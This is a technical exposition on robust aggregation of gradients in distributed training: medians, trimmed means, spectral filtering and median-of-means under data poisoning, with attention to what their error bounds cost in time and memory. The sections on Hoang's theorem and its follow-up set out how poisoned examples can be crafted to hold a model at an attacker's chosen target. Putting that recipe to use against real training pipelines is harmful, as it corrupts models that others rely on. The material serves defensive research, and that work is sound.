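The fraction becomes large when some clean points lie very close to the geometric median, and then the bias can be large too. Suppose that 99% of the clean points are standard normal in a million dimensions and the other 1% are near-duplicates of one another, 10 units from the centre. The true mean is 0.1 units from the centre. Because the duplicates all pull in the same direction, they can hold the geometric median at their location, 9.9 units from the true mean. The variance in that direction is only about 2, so the error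 is about seven standard deviations. This error arises without any poisoning, although an adversary could produce the same picture.

Karimireddy and colleagues describe a similar failure in training with no attacker present. In an unbalanced set of handwritten digits, half the examples belonged to one class, a quarter to the next, and so on. Gradients from the same class lie close together, so both medians fell near those of the one or two largest classes, and the trained model ignored the other eight. They suggest that medians may suffice for standard image recognition with large batches, where gradient noise is nearly normal, but urge caution with unbalanced data and language tasks.

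### Where √(εd) comes from

Security papers often give the error of simple estimators as √(εd) instead of ε√d. At ε = 0.01 and d = 1,000,000, that is 100 instead of 10, ignoring constants. The larger figure comes from assuming only that the clean data have variance at most 1 in every direction.

Suppose that, in one dimension, 99% of the observed values are 0 and 1% are 10. If every clean value is 0 and an adversary added the tens, the true mean is 0. If the tens are part of the clean data and the adversary added more values in the same proportions, the true mean is 0.1 and the variance is 0.99, which the assumption allows. No estimator can tell these cases apart, so any estimator must be off by at least 0.05 in one of them. For general ε, the rare value is 1/√ε and the unavoidable error is √ε/2. Normal data rule out the second case, because a normal distribution with variance 1 almost never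 produces a 10.

If every coordinate looks like this, a rule that treats each one separately must be off by at least 0.05 in all of them in one of the two cases, so its total error is at least 0.05√d, or 50 in a million dimensions. A rule that looks at whole points can do much better. Diakonikolas and Kane note that taking trimmed means along every direction, not just along the axes, reduces the total error to order √ε, the best possible, though the computation takes exponential time.

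Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, list √(εd) as the worst-case error of the coordinate-wise trimmed mean and of both medians. This is right for the trimmed mean but too low for the medians. When ε is 0, √(εd) is also 0, but the coordinate-wise median is still off by 307 on exponential data and the geometric median by 9.9 in the example with duplicates. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, give a safe bound of √d, without ε, for all three.

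*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) reports robustness coefficients that differ in the same way between the trimmed mean and the medians. When f of the n vectors are bad, the trimmed mean's squared error is at most of order f/n times the total variance of the honest vectors. For the medians, the factor is a constant, even when f/n is tiny.

For the worst distribution with bounded variance, an adversary can cause an error of order √ε per coordinate. Choudhary and colleagues also write that this is true of any distribution with bounded variance, but on normal data the median moves by only 1.25ε.

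### Sampling noise

Even without an adversary, the average of n standard normal points misses the true mean by about √(d/n), and the coordinate-wise median misses it by about 1.25√(d/n). The median's sampling error equals its contamination error at n = 1/ε², or 10,000 points for ε = 0.01. This threshold is the same as in one dimension because both errors grow by the same factor √d.

| Clean points n (d = 1,000,000, ε = 0.01) | Average of the clean points alone | Geometric median under attack | Coordinate-wise median under attack |
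|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 33.2 | 41.6 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 14.2 | 17.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 10.2 | 12.7 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 12.7 |

The second column shows what an analyst could achieve after removing every bad point, so it is a fair target. With 1,000 points, the geometric median under attack is only 5% further from the truth than this target. The full loss of order √d appears only when the best estimator's noise has fallen to about ε. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, this takes on the order of d/ε² points, or 10 billion here.

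However, two errors of the same total length can be spread differently across directions. With 10,000 points, the average's noise of 10 is spread over a million directions, so it is about 0.01 along any direction chosen in advance. The error the adversary causes, 10 or 12.7, lies entirely along one direction, which the adversary chooses. If that direction matters more than others, the attack does far more harm than noise of the same length.

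### What few points do to spectral filtering

Spectral filtering looks for directions in which the data vary too much, but a small clean sample already varies too much in many directions. Take the direction of any one clean point. That point lies about √d from the mean, so it contributes about d/n to the variance in this direction all by itself. With a million dimensions and 1,000 points, that is 1,000, although the true variance is 1. Chance overlaps between points push the maximum slightly higher, to about

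(1 + √(d/n))² = d/n + 2√(d/n) + 1.

The formula gives 121 for 10,000 points and about 1,060 for 1,000 points. A filter set for a variance near 1 would keep discarding clean points. The variance limit of 1.05 that earlier guaranteed an error of 0.025 is realistic only with about 1.6 billion points, or 1,640 per dimension. The experiments in *Being Robust* used 1,000 points per dimension, for which the formula gives 1.06.

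The analyst can raise the limit to match the sample size. By the variance argument behind filtering, if the filter stops once no direction has variance above λ, the remaining bad points can move the average by at most about √(ελ). This bound is 1.1 for 10,000 points and 3.3 for 1,000 points, about a tenth of the sampling noise in each case. When d is much larger than n, the bound is close to √ε × √(d/n), so the contamination error stays below the noise at any small ε.

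Practical filters need more slack than that. In Choudhary and colleagues' general scheme, the filter stops once the largest directional variance is within roughly 4.5 to 9 times that of the clean sample. For 1,000 points, the upper threshold is about 9,600. Half-normal points raise the variance along the diagonal to only about 6,300, so the filter would accept them all, and the average would be off by 8.0 in addition to its noise. With the lower threshold of about 4,800, the filter would not accept them all.

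The same effect loosens the bound that Lee and colleagues prove. The bound has no factor of d, but it is a multiple of the spread of the received clean vectors. With 1,000 such vectors, that spread is about 33 instead of 1.

### Median-of-means

**Median-of-means** reduces the bias caused by skew. The analyst divides the data at random into groups of m points, averages each group and takes a median of the group averages. The distribution of group averages is more symmetric than that of single points, so its median lies closer to the mean. For exponential data, the bias per coordinate falls from 0.307 to about 1/(3m).

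But a single extreme point spoils the average of its whole group. If a fraction ε of the points are bad and each group has m points, up to a fraction of about εm of the groups are bad. The good group averages have standard deviation 1/√m, so the median shifts by about 1.25 × εm/√m, or 1.25ε√m. Larger groups therefore reduce the bias but increase the contamination error.

| Group size m (exponential data, d = 1,000,000, ε = 0.01) | Groups with a bad point | Error without adversary | Worst-case error |
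|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 307 | 317 |
| 10 | 10% | 33 | 74 |
| 40 | 33% | 8 | 110 |
| 70 | 51% | 5 | unlimited |

These figures are for the coordinate-wise median of the group averages. Balancing 1/(3m) against ε√m gives a group size of order ε^(−2/3) and an error per coordinate of order ε^(2/3). In *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, De Juan and Mazuelas (2025) prove that for some skewed distributions with light tails, no group size gives an error of smaller order. The trimmed mean does give a smaller order, and its error in the example above is 47 instead of 74.

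Median-of-means reaches the best possible order of error, √ε per coordinate, when the analyst knows only that the variance is finite. De Juan and Mazuelas use groups of 40 to 50 points to achieve this at ε = 0.01. The same group size gives an error of order √ε even on normal data, where the plain median's error is of order ε. An analyst who does not know the shape of the data therefore cannot choose a group size that is best in every case.

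With grouping, the error still grows with dimension, both for median-of-means applied to each coordinate and for the geometric median of group averages. Under bounded variance, the coordinate-wise version has a total error of order √(εd), a bound that is not guaranteed for a plain median. On standard normal data with groups of 10, the geometric version has a worst-case error of about 34, compared with 10.1 without grouping. Grouping does fix the problem with near-duplicates, reducing the error from 9.9 to below 0.01, because the duplicates end up in different groups and the group averages no longer coincide.

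The geometric version also protects against unlucky samples from heavy-tailed data. Bertolotti, Russo and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Optimal Sublinear Algorithms for Mean Estimation*, consider an analyst who samples from a large fixed dataset and accepts a probability δ of missing a target accuracy. In the worst case the plain average needs a sample that grows like 1/δ, while the geometric median of group averages needs one that grows like log(1/δ). For a failure probability of one in a million, these factors are 1,000,000 and 14. Minsker and Strawn show that the price on clean data is small for a broad class of distributions. With k groups and N points in total, the error is at most a constant times

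√(total variance/N) + √(largest directional variance × k/N).

The first term is the noise in the average itself. For a million standard normal points in a million dimensions, split into groups of 10, the first term is 1 and the second is 0.32. Neither result accounts for an adversary.

In distributed training, *bucketing* applies the same idea to the workers' gradients, averaging them in random groups and then combining the averages with a robust rule. Allouah and colleagues object that an unlucky grouping badly weakens the worst-case guarantee. They instead replace each vector with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, including itself. This deterministic step reduces the medians' squared error to order f/n times the total variance, the same order as for the trimmed mean. Gaucher and colleagues have since generalised the step and improved its guarantees. For standard normal gradients,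 these guarantees still allow an error of order √(εd).

Whether it is safe to average gradients before taking a median depends on what the adversary controls. If it controls whole workers, each honest worker can average its gradient over a large batch of examples, which reduces skew without raising the share of bad vectors. But if the adversary poisons 1% of the examples in a shared dataset, about 63% of random batches of 100 contain at least one poisoned example, so most of the batch gradients going into the median are contaminated.

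## How does a wrong average gradient become a wrong model?

In machine learning, the mean to be estimated is usually a gradient, and a training run uses thousands of them in sequence. Errors in these gradients may leave the finished model far from the one that clean data alone would have produced.

### Training by gradient descent

A model is a list w of d numbers, called parameters. Training searches for the list with the smallest loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts. In linear regression, each example has a list x of d features and a label y. The model predicts w·x, and its loss on the example is (w·x − y)²/2. The gradient lists the slope of this loss for each parameter and equals (w·x − y)x.

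Gradient descent averages the gradients of all the examples and takes a small step downhill:

new w = w − η × (average gradient),

where η is the step size. It then recomputes the gradients at the new w and repeats. Each example supplies a vector with one coordinate per parameter, so the dimension d is now the size of the model. In distributed training, each worker supplies such a vector, averaged over its own examples.

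Robust aggregation changes only the averaging step. In *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Chen, Su and Xu (2017) proposed that the server combine the workers' gradients by median-of-means, using the geometric median. With q bad workers and N examples in total, the final error in the parameters is of order √(dq/N), compared with √(d/N) if no worker is bad. Yin and colleagues (2018) used the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean instead.

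### From gradient error to parameter error

Suppose the loss curves upward by at least μ in every direction, which is called strong convexity. The gradient is zero at the best model w*. Along any straight line away from w*, the slope rises by at least μ per unit of distance, so the gradient at distance r has length at least μr.

Now suppose that the aggregation rule is never off by more than b. Training stalls where the aggregated gradient is zero, and the true gradient there has length at most b. Therefore μr ≤ b, or

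r ≤ b/μ.

An adversary can reach this limit. If the loss is quadratic with the same curvature μ in every direction, and the adversary shifts every aggregated gradient by b in a fixed direction, training converges to a point exactly b/μ from the optimum.

Analyzing gradient descent one step at a time gives the same limit. For small enough η, each step multiplies the distance from w* by at most 1 − ημ, and the aggregation error adds at most ηb. These two effects balance at a distance of b/μ. *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, by Liu, Huang and colleagues, proves a bound of this form, the sum of 2b/μ and a term that shrinks at every step.

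In the setting of the half-normal example, with d = 1,000,000, ε = 0.01 and standard normal variation between gradients, the geometric median's worst-case error is 10.1. With μ = 1, an adversary can hold the parameters up to 10.1 from the optimum, while the smallest distance any estimator can guarantee is between 0.013 and 0.018. The excess loss is at most b²/(2μ), where b is the gradient error. It can reach 51 for the geometric median, but cannot exceed about 0.00016 for an estimator with an error of 0.0177.

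A smaller μ makes the model's error larger. The geometric median's worst-case error is about the same in every direction, so the adversary can push the gradient estimate in the direction where the loss is flattest.

*Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) puts the results of Yin and colleagues in the same terms, treating robust aggregation as a source of inexact gradients. For the coordinate-wise median, its bound on the gradient error includes a term of order ε√(d/n), where n is the number of examples per worker. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) finds that the resulting error in the parameters is, in the worst case, √d times larger than the theoretical minimum when only the largest directional variance is bounded.

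Over many steps, an attack no larger than the sampling noise in a single step can dominate the final error. In the earlier example with 3 bad workers out of 20, the noise in the honest average was about 0.24√d, and an attack on the geometric median added roughly 0.18√d. If honest workers draw fresh examples at every step, their noise changes direction and mostly averages out, while the attack can keep its direction. With ημ = 0.01, the noise leaves the parameters about 0.017√d/μ from the optimum, and the attack moves them by about 0.18√d/μ.

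The b/μ bound requires strong convexity, which the losses of most neural networks lack. Without it, training can stall wherever the true gradient has length at most b, and such points may be far from any good model.

### When the adversary can choose the model

The b/μ bound treats b as fixed, but in linear regression b grows as the model gets worse. Suppose the features are standard normal and the honest labels are exactly w*·x. At distance r from w*, the average honest gradient has length r, but a single honest gradient typically has length about r√d. The geometric median's error is roughly εr√d. With a million parameters and 1% poisoned points, that is 10r, ten times the gradient the adversary needs to cancel. This holds for every r, so the adversary can make training stall at any distance from w*.

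Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, turns this idea into a theorem about linear and logistic regression, where logistic regression predicts the probability of a yes-or-no label. The training set has H honest points and P poisoned ones, and the trainer takes the geometric median of all their gradients at every step. Suppose that

- the honest features are isotropic, meaning that rotating them does not change their distribution,
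- d is at least 1,024,
- H ≥ 6,272 d ln d, and
- d ≥ 169H²/P².

For any target model, with probability at least 1 − 2/d over the honest data, the adversary can then choose P points that make the aggregated gradient at the target zero, so if training reaches the target, it stays there. The theorem also covers the clipped mean, which shortens any gradient longer than a chosen length before averaging.

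With H > P, the adversary cannot move the geometric median of the gradients arbitrarily far, because the median's breakdown point is one half. But the adversary can control the model without a huge gradient, just by making the aggregated gradient zero at the parameters it wants the model to reach.

The proof uses the fact that each point has one vote of length 1, and has four steps:

1. The adversary picks points whose gradients at the target are zero. These gradients lie exactly where the median should be, and P points at one location can hold the median there against any outside pull of up to P. The attack therefore works if the honest votes add up to a vector of length at most P.
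2. An honest gradient is a multiple of the feature vector x, so its vote is x/‖x‖ or the exact opposite. In high dimensions this vote is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction, including the direction towards the true model. The average honest vote has length at most 12/√d, however the honest points are labelled.
3. By chance, the sum of H votes can differ from H times their average. With probability at least 1 − 2/d, the difference is at most 56√(2H ln d). The condition H ≥ 6,272 d ln d makes this at most H/√d.
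4. The honest votes therefore add up to at most 12H/√d + H/√d = 13H/√d. This is no more than P when d ≥ 169H²/P².

The threshold depends only on the ratio H/P. Collecting ten times as much data from the same sources does not help, because the honest and poisoned data grow in proportion.

### How far the theorem reaches

For H/P = 100, or about 1% poisoned data, the threshold is 1.69 million parameters. Hoang concludes that linear models with millions of parameters trained on web data are "highly insecure". At that size, however, the condition H ≥ 6,272 d ln d requires about 150 billion honest points. Few linear models have training sets that large, and the adversary would have to add 1.5 billion poisoned points.

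Hoang gives a separate condition for fewer honest points, P ≥ 728√(H ln d), but the steps of the proof give 728√(2H ln d), or about 1,030√(H ln d). With a million honest points and a million parameters, this requires about 3.8 million poisoned points, so the theorem doesn't apply when the poisoned points are a minority.

The constants are much larger than they need to be, however. A random unit vector in d dimensions has an average component of about 0.8/√d along a fixed direction, not 12/√d. The random part of the sum of H votes typically has length √H. Combining the two by the Pythagorean theorem, the adversary needs about

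P = √(0.64H²/d + H)

poisoned points. For a million honest points this gives:

| Model size d | Poisoned points needed | Share of all data |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 0.80% |
| 100,000 | 2,700 | 0.27% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,300 | 0.13% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.10% |

These figures are typical when the labels are noise-free, and the adversary needs no more than this for other labels. At H/P = 100, the threshold falls from 1.69 million parameters to about 6,400, and a million honest points are more than enough. The theorem therefore understates the danger for data that meet its assumptions.

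The proof does not show that training reaches the target. For linear regression, Hoang suggests a simple attack that draws the poisoned features from the honest distribution and labels them with the target model's predictions. Nobody could recognise these points from their features, and their gradients at the target are zero. But just beside the target, their gradients are short vectors that point in scattered directions and no longer hold the median at zero. The honest gradients then shift the median so that the next step moves the model further from the target and towards the true model, which means an ordinary training run would not settle at the target.

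The adversary can solve this problem by choosing the features. If it knows the starting model, which is often all zeros, it can give every poisoned example the same short feature vector, pointing from the starting model towards the target, and the label that the target model predicts. The poisoned gradients are then identical at every step. As long as the honest votes add up to less than P, the geometric median equals the poisoned gradient, and training moves straight to the target. (This fails if the path passes very close to the true model, where noise-free honest gradients shrink to zero and their votes align.) Thousands of identical examples are easy to spot, so a real adversary would have to give up some effectiveness to disguise them.

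Hoang agrees that control over the features is essential. An adversary who can only change labels has to use feature vectors nearly perpendicular to the direction it wants, and Hoang estimates that such attacks are √d times less harmful. The theorem is therefore most relevant where outsiders supply whole examples, such as web pages or captioned images.

Real features are also rarely isotropic. For normal features with unequal variances and noise-free labels, the vote calculation still works if we replace d by the total variance divided by the variance along the line from the true model to the target. Suppose that a million features have variances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, for a total of about 14.4. With 1% poisoned data, the adversary can hold the model away from the truth along a direction when this ratio exceeds about 6,400, which is the case for all but the first 440 or so directions. The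 features vary little along those remaining directions, but the adversary can still make the predictions badly wrong by choosing a distant enough target. A low effective rank therefore limits the geometric median's error in a single gradient but does not make training safe in this example.

### Experiments with model size

Hoang also tested whether a larger model does worse under attack. The experiments use the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean instead of the geometric median, partly because an adversary can make the known fast algorithms for the geometric median either inaccurate or slow. The theorem does not apply in general to the two methods tested. For example, if the true model lies along a coordinate axis, the coordinate-wise problem is essentially one-dimensional.

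The synthetic experiments used 5,000 honest points with standard normal features, 5,000 per point for linear regression and 1,000 for logistic regression. The true model gave the k-th feature a weight of 1/√k, so the first features were the most informative. Hoang trained models on only the first d features and varied d. At every step, the attack sent P gradients that pointed from the current model towards the right answer, each 1,000 times as long as the distance between the two. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so these pushed the model away from the right answer. Hoang repeated every run with 10 random seeds.

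As d grew, the error first fell, because the model could use more information, and then rose. It eventually exceeded the error of a model with all parameters set to zero, which by Hoang's measure is about 9.1 for linear regression and 0.69 for logistic regression. Two poisoned gradients among 5,002 seriously damaged linear regression with the trimmed mean. The coordinate-wise median was less vulnerable, but poisoning less than 1% of the gradients badly harmed it too. The best model size shrank as the number of poisoned gradients grew.

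The b/μ bound suggests that growing aggregation error is only part of the explanation. In linear regression with H honest points and d standard normal features, the smallest curvature of the training loss, μ, is about (1 − √(d/H))². For H = 5,000, this is 0.31 at d = 1,000, 0.0026 at d = 4,500, and practically zero at d = 5,000. Dividing by a very small μ turns a tiny gradient error into a large parameter error, which probably contributes to the damage from just two poisoned gradients. Separating the two effects would require increasing H along with d. Logistic regression also overfitted without any attack, and the coordinate-wise median had a lasting error of its own because it differs from the mean on skewed gradients.

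The other experiments used two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothing), each with 60,000 training examples. Hoang passed each image through d fixed random features and trained a linear classifier on the results, using the trimmed mean. With ten classes, the classifier had 10d parameters. Each training batch held 1,000 examples, and the mildest attack Hoang describes corrupted one gradient per batch, or 0.1%.

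The loss on held-out images followed the same U-shape, and the largest models did very poorly even though the attacks corrupted at most 1% of the gradients. These features are not isotropic, so the pattern does not depend on isotropy. The classifier resembles a two-layer neural network with a frozen first layer, but it is linear in its trained parameters.

### Poisoned data and corrupted gradients

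All of these experiments corrupted the gradients directly, which gives the adversary more freedom than adding data. Someone who adds examples must choose them before training starts, and the trainer then computes their gradients correctly. A hostile worker can send any vector at every step and adapt it to the current model. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) notes that a hostile worker can always imitate data poisoning by training honestly on bad data. Imitating a gradient attack by adding data is harder.

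For a single step of linear regression, an attacker can easily produce any desired gradient g at the current model w by adding an example with features g and label w·g − 1. The prediction error on that example is 1, so its gradient is g. Hoang calls this gradient inversion and uses it to justify experiments with gradients instead of data.

Gradient inversion is a weak justification for the attack used in the experiments. The attack's gradients push the model away from the right answer and get longer as it moves away. A fixed example in linear regression cannot do this because its loss is convex. As the model moves in the direction of the example's push, the push weakens and eventually reverses. Gradient inversion can reproduce the corrupted gradient at the point where training ended, but not along the whole path to it. The experiments may therefore overstate what the same number of poisoned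 examples could do.

Hoang also claims gradient inversion for logistic regression, but this claim is false in general. The gradient of a logistic example with label 0 is s(w·x)x, where s turns any number into a probability. The inner product of w with this gradient is (w·x) × s(w·x), which is never below about −0.28. The same bound holds for label 1, so no single example can produce a gradient with a lower inner product. The theorem for the geometric median still holds, because its proof needs only an example with zero gradient, and an example whose features are all zero has one.

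*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves a broader result for personalised federated learning, where each user has a personal model and a penalty on its distance from a shared model. The shared model is the average of the personal models if the penalty uses squared distances, and their geometric median if it uses unsquared distances.

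They assume that every user's loss is convex, that the step size is constant and that a user who supplies enough honest data gets back a personal model close to the one that generated the data. Then a gradient attack that settles down to a fixed vector can bring the shared model to a given target if and only if a poisoned dataset can bring it arbitrarily close to the same target. To convert the attack, the adversary

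1. finds the fixed vector g to which the gradient attack converges,
2. works out which personal model would make an honest user send g when the shared model is at the target, and
3. labels a large number of examples with that personal model, so that training reproduces it.

An attacker may need many poisoned examples. For linear regression with squared distances, Farhadkhani and colleagues show that one is enough, but with N users its features have to grow in proportion to N and its label in proportion to N², so a basic check for outliers could catch it. With ordinary-sized features, the attack takes on the order of N² examples. In an experiment on handwritten digits, they simulated 10 honest users with 6,000 images each, and 2,000 poisoned images were enough for an effective attack. That attack targeted squared distances, which amounts to averaging, and their gradient attack failed when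 they switched to plain distances. The experiment is therefore evidence for the geometric median as much as for the danger of poisoned data.

The equivalence also implies limits on what any defence can achieve. If one of 100 users is bad, no algorithm can guarantee the shared model a squared error below (1/99)² times the largest squared distance between two honest users' models.

The theorem is narrower than *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* suggests when it calls the two kinds of attack equivalent. It does not cover the coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean of gradients, or attacks that never converge. Deep neural networks generally don't meet its conditions, because swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not the predictions. Data therefore cannot determine a unique model. Farhadkhani and colleagues suggest that the theorem essentially applies when training adjusts only the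 last layer, provided the adversary can create inputs with any internal representation it wants.

It also matters whether the trainer aggregates over examples or over contributors. An adversary can gain votes by adding examples if the geometric median treats every example as a separate point, but needs extra accounts if each contributor gets one vote. Averaging each contributor's gradients also makes honest votes more informative, because the average gradient of n examples points towards the true model about √n times as strongly as a single gradient does, as long as n is much smaller than d. Hoang conjectures, without proof, that the threshold then rises to order nH²/P², where H and P now count contributors. With 100 honest contributors for every bad one and 10,000 examples from each, this would raise the threshold from the order of 10,000 parameters to the order of 100 million. The estimate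 assumes that all honest contributors label their data by the same rule. Disagreement between them would make their votes less consistent and the adversary's task easier.

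## Can the more accurate estimators be run on billions of parameters?

Spectral filtering requires finding the direction in which the gradients vary most. The textbook method computes this direction from the covariance matrix, which is far too large for a big model. Two standard methods find the same direction without that matrix, using close to the same amount of computation as the geometric median.

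A gradient of 2^30 parameters, about 1.07 billion, takes 4.3 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers, and a hundred such gradients take about 430 gigabytes. Their covariance matrix has 2^60 entries and would take 4.6 billion gigabytes.

A server can compute a plain average by adding each gradient to a running total and then discarding it. The medians and the filters both need the individual gradients, so robust estimation in general requires the 430 gigabytes, though this data can be spread across several machines.

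### Finding the direction without the matrix

**Power iteration** starts from a random direction v and repeatedly multiplies it by the covariance matrix, without ever writing the matrix down. After subtracting the average from the n gradients, each round has three steps:

1. Compute the inner product of every gradient with v, which gives n numbers.
2. Multiply each gradient by its number, add up the results and divide by n.
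3. Rescale the sum to length 1 and use it as the new v.

A round takes about 2·n·d multiplications. It multiplies the part of v along each principal direction by the variance in that direction, so the direction of largest variance soon dominates. In the half-normal example with unlimited data, the variance is about 6,300 along the diagonal and 0.99 elsewhere. A random v has a component of about 0.001 along the diagonal. One round increases this to 6.3, compared with about 1 for the rest of v, and a second round increases it to 40,000. When the two largest variances are nearly equal, v takes longer to settle, but the filter can use any direction whose variance is close to the maximum, and on the order of log d rounds are enough to find one.

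The other method uses the n-by-n **inner-product matrix**, which holds the inner product of every pair of gradients, again with the average subtracted. For 100 gradients, it has 10,000 entries and takes 40 kilobytes. The gradients do not vary in any direction perpendicular to all of them, so the direction of largest variance is a combination of the gradients. The matrix's top eigenvector gives the n coefficients of this combination. These coefficients are also proportional to the gradients' positions along that direction, and the filter uses only these positions to select which gradients to remove.

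Computing the inner-product matrix takes about n²d/2 multiplications. To remove a gradient, the filter deletes its row and column and adjusts the other entries for the new average. It doesn't need to read the gradients again until it averages the remaining ones. For a single search with 40 rounds of power iteration, using the inner-product matrix takes less computation for up to about 160 gradients. That limit is higher if the filter has to search repeatedly.

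Trainers who compute the gradients themselves may not have to store them. *Sven* (2026), which introduces an optimisation method and does not deal with poisoning, obtains the inner-product matrix for a batch of examples from one forward and one backward pass. For a layer that processes each example once, the inner product of two examples' gradients equals the inner product of their inputs to the layer times the inner product of their error signals at its output. With 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this takes about 8,200 multiplications instead of 16.8 million. The shortcut does not apply in this simple form when a layer processes many positions per example, as in a language model. It also does not help against hostile workers, because they send gradient vectors that are already computed.

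### What the medians cost

The coordinate-wise median is the easiest robust estimator to run. Each coordinate's median depends only on that coordinate's n values, so machines holding different coordinates don't have to communicate.

The geometric median requires distances between whole gradients. The usual algorithm computes the distance from the current estimate to every gradient, averages the gradients with each weighted by one over its distance, and repeats. A round takes about as much computation as a round of power iteration. The algorithm can also use the inner-product matrix to compute these distances.

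| Operation on 100 gradients of 2^30 parameters | Arithmetic operations, roughly | Working memory beyond the gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.1 trillion | 4.3 GB |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.3 trillion | 4.3 GB |
| Geometric median, each round | 0.2 trillion | 4.3 GB |
| Power iteration, each round | 0.2 trillion | 4.3 GB |
| Inner-product matrix, once | 5 trillion | 40 KB |
| Full covariance matrix, once | 58 million trillion | 4.6 billion GB |

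Acharya, Hashemi and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Training in High Dimensions via Block Coordinate Geometric Median Descent*, consider that even the geometric median takes too much computation for training in high dimensions. They apply it to a chosen block of coordinates at a time, with a memory mechanism, and keep the breakdown point of one half. If they are right, the same objection applies to spectral filtering, so it gives no reason to prefer the geometric median.

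### Is the obstacle fundamental?

Security papers call an aggregation rule "strong" if its error bound does not grow with d. Choudhary and colleagues argue that all such rules face a fundamental computational bottleneck. They prove that on certain datasets, anyone with a strong rule can use its output to find the direction of largest variance with little extra work, so a strong rule can't be much faster than the best method for finding that direction. They state that the best known methods need order d³ operations, and they estimate that this takes 150 seconds on one processor core for d = 10,000.

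The second part does not hold for this problem. Fully analysing an arbitrary d-by-d matrix takes on the order of d³ operations, but the covariance matrix of n gradients has a special form that both methods above use to avoid that work. For 100 gradients with 10,000 coordinates, computing the inner-product matrix takes about 50 million multiplications, which is well under a second. The theorem then implies only that a strong rule needs roughly the time it takes to read the data, which is no obstacle.

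Having to repeat the search is a more serious problem than running it once. Dong, Hopkins and Li point out in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019) that an adversary can spread the added points over d perpendicular directions. A filter that handles one direction at a time may then need d rounds, which brings the total computation to order nd², ignoring logarithms.

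Theorists had solved this problem before the security papers appeared. Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge (2018), in *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time*, gave an algorithm that runs in time nearly proportional to nd for a fixed ε. According to Dong and colleagues, the running time also contains a factor of 1/ε⁶, which is a trillion at ε = 0.01. Dong and colleagues' algorithm removes this factor and still has an error of order √ε when the clean variance is at most 1 in every direction.

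It does so by scoring the points along many directions at once. If Σ is the covariance matrix and μ the average, the score of a point x is

(x − μ)ᵀ U (x − μ), where U = exp(αΣ)/trace(exp(αΣ)).

With α = 0, every direction has equal weight and the score is the squared distance from the average, divided by d. With a very large α, only the direction of largest variance counts. Values in between give weight to every direction with unusually large variance, so one round can detect several groups of added points. Dong and colleagues used the scoring to detect outliers in up to 8,192 dimensions, but did not run the complete mean-estimation algorithm.

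*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) introduced the Covariance-bound Agnostic Filter, earlier called the Covariance-Agnostic Filter. It uses the gradients' covariance but needs no bound on it in advance. Every gradient starts with a weight of 1. In each round, the filter finds the direction of largest variance and lowers each gradient's weight in proportion to its squared distance from the average along that direction. The furthest gradient's weight drops to zero, so with f bad gradients the filter finishes within about 2f rounds, which is a small number when there are few gradients. It needs no threshold because it returns the weighted average from the round in which the largest variance was lowest.

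With power iteration, the filter's running time is of order fnd log d. If one gradient in 100 is bad, Allouah and colleagues guarantee an error of at most 0.25 times the honest gradients' standard deviation in their most variable direction, whatever d is. They tested the filter on a network with 431,080 parameters.

### Filtering in blocks

Earlier implementations of strong rules built covariance matrices. To fit these in memory, they split the coordinates into blocks, filtered each block separately and joined the results. Lee and colleagues measured 35 seconds per training step for blocks of 1,000 coordinates and 263 seconds for blocks of 5,000.

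Splitting loses most of the benefit. Suppose the clean variance is at most 1 in every direction, so that a filter guarantees an error of order √ε. With B blocks, an adversary can cause an error of √ε in each. The blocks are perpendicular to one another, so by the Pythagorean theorem the total can reach

√(ε + ε + … + ε) = √(εB).

For 2^30 parameters and blocks of 1,000, B is about 1.07 million. At ε = 0.01, the total is about 104, ignoring constants, compared with 0.1 for a filter that treats each gradient as a whole. The block total is only about 32 times better than the √(εd), or 3,277, from treating every coordinate separately.

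In the half-normal example, splitting the million coordinates into blocks of 1,000 makes the added points much harder to detect. Within one block, their average is only 25 units from the true mean, and the variance along the block's diagonal is 7.3, compared with 6,300 along the diagonal of the full space. A filter that tolerates nine times the clean variance would flag none of the 1,000 blocks, and the average over all coordinates would still be off by 8.0.

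Choudhary and colleagues found that such errors also build up across blocks during training of real image-recognition networks, and can remove most of the networks' accuracy.

This weakness is avoidable on the same hardware, because an inner product over all the coordinates is the sum of the inner products over the blocks. Each machine can compute the n-by-n matrix of inner products between the n gradients for its own block, and a server can add the matrices and filter once. Filtering then gives the same result as it would with whole gradients, and for 100 gradients each machine sends 40 kilobytes.

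### RandEigen

Lee and colleagues proposed a different solution in 2025. Their algorithm, **RandEigen**, shortens the gradients at random and searches for the direction of largest variance among the shortened versions:

1. Multiply every gradient by the same random matrix, which reduces it from d numbers to k = 100 log d. For 2^30 parameters, k is about 2,100.
2. Use power iteration on the short vectors to estimate the largest variance and its direction.
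3. Stop if that variance differs from the previous round's by less than one part in 100,000.
4. Stop if no more than (1 − 5ε)n gradients remain, or after 2εn rounds.
5. Otherwise, measure each short vector's distance from the average along the direction found, and divide it by the largest such distance. Remove each gradient with the resulting probability, so that the furthest one always goes, and return to step 2.

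When it stops, RandEigen averages the remaining gradients at full length. It needs to know ε but not how much clean gradients vary. The rule in step 3 replaces a preset threshold, on the reasoning that the largest variance stabilizes once the harmful gradients are gone.

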